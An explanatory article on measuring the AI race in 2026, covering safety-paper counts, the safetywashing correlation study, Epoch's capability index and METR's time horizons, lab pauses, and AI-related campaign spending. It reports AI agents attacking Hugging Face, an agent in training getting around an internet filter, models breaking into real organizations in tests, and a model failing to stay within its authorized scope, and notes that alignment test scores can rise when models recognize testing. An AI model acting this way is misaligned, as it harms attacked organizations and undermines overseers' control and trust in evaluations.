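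Four topics make up 73% of the safety papers. Interpretability has 657 and alignment training 457, followed by adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286. Far fewer papers cover the topics closest to decelerationists' worst fears, with 34 on scheming and deception and only nine, in eight years, on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

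The tracker's makers also searched the full texts for links to dedicated safety organizations and funders. They found such links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 (56%), but in only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026 (16%). They think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to explain the drop. Safety has become a normal topic for machine-learning researchers, and a head count based on safety organizations would leave most of them out. Like head counts, paper counts are a poor proxy for support for a slowdown.

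### A broader definition of safety

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a different method to estimate the safety share. It estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes the field as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. That includes the reliability of self-driving cars, as well as explainability, bias and fairness, most of which the tracker puts in other classes. Georgetown staff labeled a sample of articles, and ETO built a classifier to imitate their judgments across a huge database of English-language research. ETO deliberately chose this broad definition. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes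 that some people in the field dislike this wider use of "safety" while others welcome it.

The tracker's share of safety papers is higher than ETO's (8.3% compared with 2%), even though its definition is narrower, mainly because the two cover different years. Of the tracker's 31,566 papers from 2019 to 2024, 585 (1.9%) were about safety.

ETO's newer data cover the same six years and allow a rough estimate of safety's share of AI research. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share is therefore about 2.8%. The broad definition gives a higher figure for the same period, but only slightly, because ETO's count of AI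 articles also includes many that apply AI to medicine or engineering and have nothing to do with safety.

The growth rates differ much more. ETO's count of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, while the tracker's grew elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. Fairness and robustness were already established subjects at the start of these periods, whereas research on misaligned frontier models had barely begun.

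ETO also breaks the numbers down by country, which bears on the argument that only Americans would slow down. Authors at Chinese organizations contributed to 12% of the safety articles, and their yearly output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American authors. Tsinghua University has more highly cited safety articles than any other organization. This is some evidence that Chinese researchers care about AI going wrong, but ETO defines safety so broadly that the figures don't show whether they worry about losing control of a superintelligence. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the true Chinese share is probably higher.

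### When one method serves both ends

Both counts require putting each paper in one class or another, which can't be done sensibly for some of the most important research. The best example is training on human feedback (RLHF).

First, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

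P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores two points more than B, people should choose A about 88% of the time. Finally, the engineers train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

People prefer an assistant that won't help poison someone, and they also prefer one that writes working code. Both preferences go into the same score, so training the model to raise that score makes it both better behaved and more useful. This is how the method could improve safety and also help set off the commercial rush around ChatGPT.

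*A genealogy of AI safety* follows the method through preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a conference. The number of preprints dealing with it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. The tracker found 744 safety papers of every kind at the 2025 conferences. Preprints far outnumber accepted papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but deciding whether to count this one method as safety could clearly change the safety share a great deal.

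A method has the same effects whatever its inventors intended, so a better test than intent is whether it improves safety more than it improves everything else. This is close to Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Training on human feedback does badly on this test if it brought the commercial rush forward by years, and well if companies would have released powerful models anyway, with less control over them. There is no way to be sure which is true, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without it.

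### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used data to examine a narrower question, whether the benchmarks that safety researchers try to improve measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Several members of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, so the paper wasn't an accelerationist attack on safety research.

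The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated one capabilities score per model, using the combination of test scores that varied most across the models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

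| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
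| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so by that standard the first four benchmarks are hardly distinguishable from capability tests. MT-Bench measures roughly what training on human feedback aims for. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

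The correlations compare different models, so they don't show that half of all safety papers are really about capabilities. Researchers often test a new method on one fixed model, where general capability can't explain the improvement. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when Ren and colleagues compared language models, but they accept that it may work well for comparing two methods on the same model. They don't trust researchers to keep to that use once a benchmark becomes popular.

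Accelerationists could also take the top of the table as good news. If smarter models are automatically more truthful and better at recognizing moral considerations, then building them faster makes them safer sooner. But the bottom of the table shows that the more capable models of 2024 were also more sycophantic and contained more information that would help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues therefore advised safety researchers to work on the problems that larger models alone won't solve.

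These were 2024 models, and later studies have found a more mixed pattern. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, the larger models were safer in all five families tested. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to dangerous actions, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between general ability and safety. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly worse on harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys many such results and concludes that whether stronger models are safer depends on the risk and often on how one measures it.

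Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognized harmless records as harmless, the correlation fell to 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

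Wang and colleagues also show why small samples call for caution. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but when they tested 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, so their strongest correlations are unlikely to disappear with a larger sample, but the weaker ones could.

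A score can rise with capability for a rather dull reason. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) looked at models that plan physical actions, such as a robot's. A plan counts as safe only if it works and also avoids the danger, so

safe plans ≈ workable plans × share of workable plans that avoid the danger.

If a bigger model raises the share of workable plans from 50% to 90%, but still only half of those avoid the danger, the share of plans that are both workable and safe rises from 25% to 45%. The model then looks much safer even though it is no better at avoiding danger. As the open-source models in the study got bigger, their awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as their ability to plan.

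Problems that grow with capability can shrink again. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, as the 2024 results would suggest, but in the next generation the larger model was slightly less sycophantic. The negative correlations in the table therefore reflect how companies trained their models at the time, rather than a fixed effect of capability.

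Companies still use some of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticized. BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias benchmark they report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had singled out one version of it because scores mostly followed capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ follows scores on reasoning tests more closely than it follows scores on other bias tests. Combining several benchmarks wouldn't necessarily help, since they also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently.

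Ren and colleagues mention work that counts as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, and applicants who describe capabilities work as safety to please a funder. The acknowledgments of 120 of the tracker's safety papers mention Open Philanthropy, so the temptation to please a funder is real. A classifier based on abstracts can't easily detect when an author has described capabilities work as safety for this reason.

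### What never reaches a conference

AI companies have good reasons to publish their safety research and keep their capabilities research secret. A safety paper improves a company's reputation and attracts recruits, and the company loses little if competitors copy the method. A better way to train a frontier model may be worth billions, and competitors would copy it if the company published it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method.

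This makes a lab's published work a poor guide to its priorities. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety projects and 200 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 20 of the capabilities projects. Counting its papers would give a safety share of 43%, but the true share of projects is 9%. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the large companies by what they publish, and the version on a discussion forum warns that the result, though accurate, may have little to do with what its author wanted to know. Anthropic's report that safety received about 6% of its research computing in one week of July is a better clue, and nobody could have worked out that figure from its papers.

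Secrecy probably hasn't distorted the conference figures nearly as much. To bring safety's 2026 share back down to its 2024 level, the labs would have to be hiding about 12,000 capabilities papers, as many as ICLR and ICML accepted between them. But the count gives every paper equal weight. One unpublished improvement in training can speed up AI more than a thousand accepted papers, and the tracker would show no change.

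The opposite bias comes from safety researchers who never submit their work to a conference. Many of them write blog posts, technical reports or small workshop papers instead, partly because these are faster. Partly for this reason, Arb Research includes blog posts in its yearly review of technical safety work, but it relies on public information and admits that it mostly misses early-stage ideas that nobody has written up clearly. ETO also leaves out research that isn't public.

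A search beyond the three conferences finds somewhat more safety papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as safety papers, compared with 2,319 in the tracker for the same years. The search follows citations between papers, so it also misses most blog posts.

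The missing work isn't spread evenly across topics. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which specializes in control, yet the tracker has only those nine papers on control from the entire field. Control is one of the field's larger investments, but it barely appears in the conference count.

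## The pace of progress as a score

A count of conference papers misses training improvements that companies keep secret, but these usually show up in test scores once the models are released. The scores show that AI is advancing quickly, so people often treat them as proof that accelerationists are winning. The two most widely used measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

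### How the index works

No single benchmark stays useful for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new test, so someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old.

Epoch AI gets around this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Roughly, it assumes that

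expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models needn't all take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one and the latest one both took a hard test, Epoch can put all three on one scale.

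Suppose *a* is 0.1 for some benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With 10 more index points it would score 73%, with 20 more 88%, and with 30 more 95%. Anyone who watched only that benchmark would therefore think that a field gaining 10 index points every year was slowing down.

The units are arbitrary, though. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

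The choice of tests also affects the measured trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a change of pace in three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, an index built from a programming test called WeirdML V2, kept rising in a straight line. Models get only five attempts at that test and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions.

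### How the time horizon works

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its original study combined three sets of tasks, from snippets of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress within eight hours. For each model, METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures, roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

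where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

Most jobs require succeeding more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Fitting the curve to those two figures gives a *k* of about 0.58 and a horizon of just under 7 minutes at 90%.

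The test certainly provides little data on long tasks. METR put the upper limit for Opus 4.5 at more than 20 hours and thought that figure was probably noise. The Decoder also says that the test covers only 14 samples, but that can't be the whole test, since the easiest set alone has 66 tasks.

Second Thoughts complained that people had misread the original study as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years. It noted that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were useless for most tasks.

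The table gives the values from Epoch's and METR's pages. The four-month doubling time comes from estimates that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published in May and June 2026. METR's January 2026 table implied a shorter doubling time of 89 days.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Latest | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 125.8 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Up 14 to 15 points a year |
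| METR's 50% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | At least 16 hours (early Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Doubles about every 4 months |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figure for GPT-5 may be too high. METR also calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure is no longer useful for telling the best models apart.

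### Has progress sped up again?

Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since 2024. The best score grew by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, nearly twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew by about 16 points a year.

The change looks much sharper inside Anthropic. The claim that the company's pace has doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

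The result depends a lot on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models, and from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. METR says the lower figure may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

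Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by adding unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and then returned to its old rate, but the internal models rule that out.

The two indexes may also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and tasks for agents, while the top of Epoch's depends on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding skill lets AI speed up its own development.

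METR doesn't treat its estimate as precise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

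### The missing comparison

If the index rises by 15 points in a year, that is how fast AI advanced. To know what decelerationists achieved, one would also have to know how much it would have risen if nobody had campaigned for a slowdown. If it would still have risen by 15, they achieved nothing. If it would have risen by 20, they prevented a quarter of the progress that would have happened. If it would have risen by only 12, they sped AI up. This last case is possible because people worried about AI risk helped to found OpenAI and paid for Anthropic's first years. Amodei admits that having Anthropic in the lead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks the good example it sets is worth it.

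Accelerationists have the same difficulty claiming credit. METR's time horizon series starts in 2019, and time horizons were already rising before the phrase "effective accelerationism" appeared in 2022.

The changes of pace since then have mostly technical explanations. Progress sped up in 2024 when companies began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning to train their models. METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from using AI in its research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

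Chips, electricity, money and rivalry also affect the pace. If a power shortage delayed three large data centers in the same month that Congress capped training runs, the index might slow, but nobody could tell how much of the slowdown each had caused. Companies can also lose interest in the frontier for business reasons. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading. He connects this to customers' complaints about cost and to the large stakes both companies own in OpenAI and Anthropic.

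Economists often estimate what would have happened without a policy by looking at a similar group that the policy didn't affect. For an AI pause, that would mean comparing a company that paused with one that didn't, but companies react to each other. If Google speeds up because Anthropic has stopped, the gap between them exaggerates the pause's effect on AI progress as a whole. Comparing the index before and after a pause would require a stable trend, and the trend has changed since 2023.

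Decelerationists could also succeed while the score kept climbing. In his September essay, which called for a slower pace, Amodei predicted that "Progress will still seem fast". Decelerationists who expected AI to advance by 30 points in a year and held it to 20 would have achieved a great deal, even though 20 points would be the index's largest annual gain so far.

### The pauses of 2026

Deliberate slowing is clearest where companies stopped work they had planned. OpenAI's account *Path to Astra*, published in September, gives the dates of the company's first pause. Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported on OpenAI's decisions at the time, and Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* covers Anthropic's.

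| Made public | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run until August 28 | To strengthen safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got around an internet filter on September 20 |
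| September 28 | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The pretraining of its next model, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

The August pause was short and doesn't show up in Epoch's index. Six days after restarting the large run, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, which then set the record on the index.

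OpenAI's September announcement is harder to interpret. The company said it would pause training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)", which newspapers described as a halt to training its latest models. If the tool-use condition applies to all three activities, the initial training on text could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools at that stage. Reports also differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that got around the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date.

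Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of decision because the model already exists. A withheld model doesn't raise a public index, so progress would look slower by that score even if OpenAI's researchers had gained as much ability as they planned. Withholding the model matters to customers and to anyone who fears misuse, but much less to someone who fears what a model might do inside the company that built it.

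Amodei says that no incident caused Anthropic's delay and that he will extend it if security and alignment aren't good enough by January. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also held back some launches while it improved its misuse detection, and postponed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic presents these measures as experiments and hasn't promised to keep them.

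The labs may also have had reasons they didn't state. Siegler, writing in August, mentioned cynics who thought the labs wanted to shut out competitors or cut spending before going public, and suggested that the labs might just have run out of computing power. The idea that they were cutting spending before going public doesn't fit Anthropic's November delay well, since the company had already gone public. It is also unclear how much credit decelerationists deserve for OpenAI's pauses, since any company would have good reason to stop training agents that attack its business partners.

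### How much six weeks is worth

At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

That is the loss if nothing offsets the delay. It would be hard to see on a chart, because estimates of the index's yearly growth range from 14 to 16 points, and that spread is larger than the loss. If Anthropic is moving at twice the earlier trend, its six weeks amount to about 3.5 points on the same scale. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because smaller-scale research continues. That delay comes to about a tenth of a point.

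The loss looks larger when measured in time horizons. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 27% in six weeks, so a six-week delay would leave a model handling tasks of just under 16 hours rather than 20. That cut of about 21% is roughly the size of METR's correction in March, so a change in method can move the score about as much as the delay would.

Rivals may also make up for a company's delay. The frontier score is that of the best model from any company, so one company's delay lowers it only if that company would have been in front, and then by no more than its lead. If Anthropic's next model would have been three weeks ahead of the nearest competitor, a six-week delay sets the frontier back three weeks, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and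 November 18 and says that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap is good evidence that the delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, but it also suggests that other companies can make the progress Anthropic gives up. A report summarized by Fudan University reaches the same conclusion about a pause at a single laboratory, and proposes that well-funded laboratories in several countries pause together instead.

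### What outsiders can check

A delay in training is much harder for outsiders to confirm than a model's release, because the original schedule is private. The public has to take Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have started in November. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the computing power went to smaller experiments in the meantime, or whether those experiments will make the January run better than a November run would have been.

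METR's assessment is the best test so far of how much an independent group can find out. Its staff had internal data and interviewed employees over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It described three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, the last of them around or after the time Amodei called for a slower pace.

But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removal and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers can't check the calculation and have to trust METR more than they should have to. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged this problem in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research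 group says*, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a road map" for going faster.

That excuse is convenient for Anthropic, but a decelerationist has reason to take it seriously. If the missing pages explain how to double the speed of AI research, publishing them would let people measure progress more accurately, but it would also speed up AI development.

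### What a safety score would measure

All of these scores measure capabilities. Judging the race between capabilities and safety research fairly would also require a score for how well people can control the systems they build.

One candidate is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. A panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F on things like assessing risks, sharing information and planning for superintelligence. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence.

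The grades are useful for comparing companies, but they mostly describe policies and conduct. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better plan without making any model safer, or keep the same grade for three years while its models became far more dangerous. Converting the letters to numbers wouldn't help, because the step from D to C isn't necessarily equal to the step from C to B.

Incident records describe what AI systems have done. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) mentions break-ins by AI agents at American and Australian government websites and the attack on Hugging Face. A count of such events depends heavily on how much people use AI. If incidents double in a year while the use of agents grows tenfold, the rate per task falls by 80%, but twice as many organizations are attacked.

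It is also unclear what to count. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. Better monitoring also raises the count. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests dating back to April, and a less careful company might never have found out. Human extinction would not be recorded, because nobody would be left to report it.

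The labs also rate their own models. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too few people and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR viewed the August report more favorably. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

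These reviews make the ratings more believable, but the ratings still don't form a scale, because "low" in February and "low" in August could describe quite different levels of risk. Alignment tests do give numerical scores, but a rising score can mean either that the model is safer or that it has become better at recognizing when it is being tested.

Index points and safety grades have no common unit, so they cannot be compared the way an engineer compares a truck's weight with a bridge's strength in tons. To tell whether safety is keeping up, one would have to know how much safety a given level of capability requires, and that amount may not rise smoothly. Ten more index points might require only slightly better monitoring, or they might produce a system that no existing method can control.

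Time could in principle serve as the common unit. If AI will be able to do all AI research in three years and researchers need five to learn to control such a system, safety is two years behind. Forecasters can at least extrapolate the first date from a trend, but they have no such trend for the second because nobody knows what a full solution to alignment would look like or how much of it researchers already have.

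Outside evaluators can sometimes answer the narrower question of whether particular safeguards are good enough for a particular danger at current capabilities, as METR did for the July models. But their answer applies to one company's models on one date, and a model trained a month later could need a new evaluation.

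## Campaign money, votes and laws

Campaign money is easier to assign to a side than spending on chips or research, because donors mostly say which candidates and rules they want. In 2026, one side wanted light national rules and the other wanted stricter ones. Because they divided over regulation rather than speed itself, their donations only roughly match the contest between accelerationists and decelerationists.

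### How the money moves

A super PAC pays for independent expenditures, which *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* defines as spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with the candidate's campaign. The money goes mostly on ads and mailers. A super PAC has to name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, usually doesn't have to, and it can give money to a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of spending by both kinds of group to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*.

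Leading the Future, the main group on the industry's side, began in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the group is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The group supports Democrats through the committee Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

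Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Their network also has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

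That condition may make little practical difference, because if Anthropic's gift pays for the nonprofit's other work, more of the remaining money is free for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single quarter. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, the nonprofit had also received $30 million from donors it didn't name.

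The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want to make it embarrassing for any candidate to take AI money. According to Gage, their funders are tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Guardrails and its nonprofit have raised a combined $11.7 million. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy.

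### Who spent more

As of November 6, 2026, three days after the midterms, the industry's side had spent $27.9 million and the groups favoring regulation had spent $44.4 million. Gage took these totals, which include the populist groups, from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. Earlier in the year, the same tracker showed the industry ahead, with $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

The $27.9 million is probably too low. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, puts Leading the Future's spending on the primaries alone at $27.38 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites WIRED's figure of about $10 million for the general election. Together, that is about $37 million, which would cut the other side's lead from $16.5 million to about $7 million. Gage points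 to a possible reason for the difference: federal records showed $3.2 million from the network for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, while press reports gave $4.8 million.

Other counts also put the groups favoring regulation ahead.

| Count | Industry's side | Groups favoring regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
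| CNBC, to October 20 | about $34 million | $39 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million |

The CNBC figures come from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They add up to $73 million, but the article gives a total of about $78.5 million. NDTV Profit compares only the two main networks, and its figure for Public First comes from the group itself.

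Some of the larger totals may include transfers between committees. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by October 14, but $47 million of that went to other committees. Adding those transfers to the other committees' spending would count the same dollars twice.

Fuller reports were due on December 3. Super PACs have to report large ad purchases within a day or two as an election approaches, so the later reports add more about donors, transfers and bank balances than about ad spending. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) covers the early December filings but focuses on the biggest party donors and gives no new totals for the AI networks. The November 6 count is therefore provisional, and its figure for the industry is most likely to rise.

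### Money raised and money left over

A count of money raised would put the industry ahead. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its main committee had reported only $75.98 million by mid-October. Some of the difference may be money held by the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, and some may be money promised but not yet given. Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but backed out after OpenAI's employees protested.

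Meta had another $65 million in two committees that *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed as dormant in June. By then, the company's political groups had spent only $1.9 million. The $65 million would count toward a tally of money raised but add almost nothing to a tally of ads.

The bank balances were even more lopsided. In July, Leading the Future had about $31 million, while Guardrails had nearly $400,000 and Defending Our Values nearly $315,000. Leading the Future may find it harder to spend its remaining $20 million or so on Democrats in 2028, because the Democratic National Committee plans to require presidential candidates to denounce certain outside ads to join its primary debates.

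Unspent money can still influence politicians if it frightens them. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating because he feared a rich and ruthless group would scare candidates into silence about AI. If a candidate drops a promise to regulate AI because of that $31 million, the industry benefits without buying an ad. Nobody can count the candidates who kept quiet for this reason. The threat didn't work on everyone, though, since dozens of Democrats ran on anti-tech platforms and won.

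### The donors' other gifts

The industry's side is also ahead if the count includes its donors' general party giving. In Politico, Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. The four donors' combined $166 million is nearly four times the $44.4 million that the groups favoring regulation spent on ads. If the $166 million includes the $75 million they gave Leading the Future, $91 million went elsewhere. The December filings show that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC.

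There is a reasonable case for including these gifts. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports a post in which Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and a president who believes that is useful to people who want few rules. But rich donors also have opinions about taxes and cryptocurrency, and may have given for those reasons. A fair comparison would also have to count everything safety donors gave to either party for any reason.

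Elon Musk's donations can badly distort the broader count. He gave $486 million to Republican candidates and committees, far more than both AI networks combined. He signed the 2023 pause letter but also owns an AI company, so either camp could come out richer depending on which one his money is counted under. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won.

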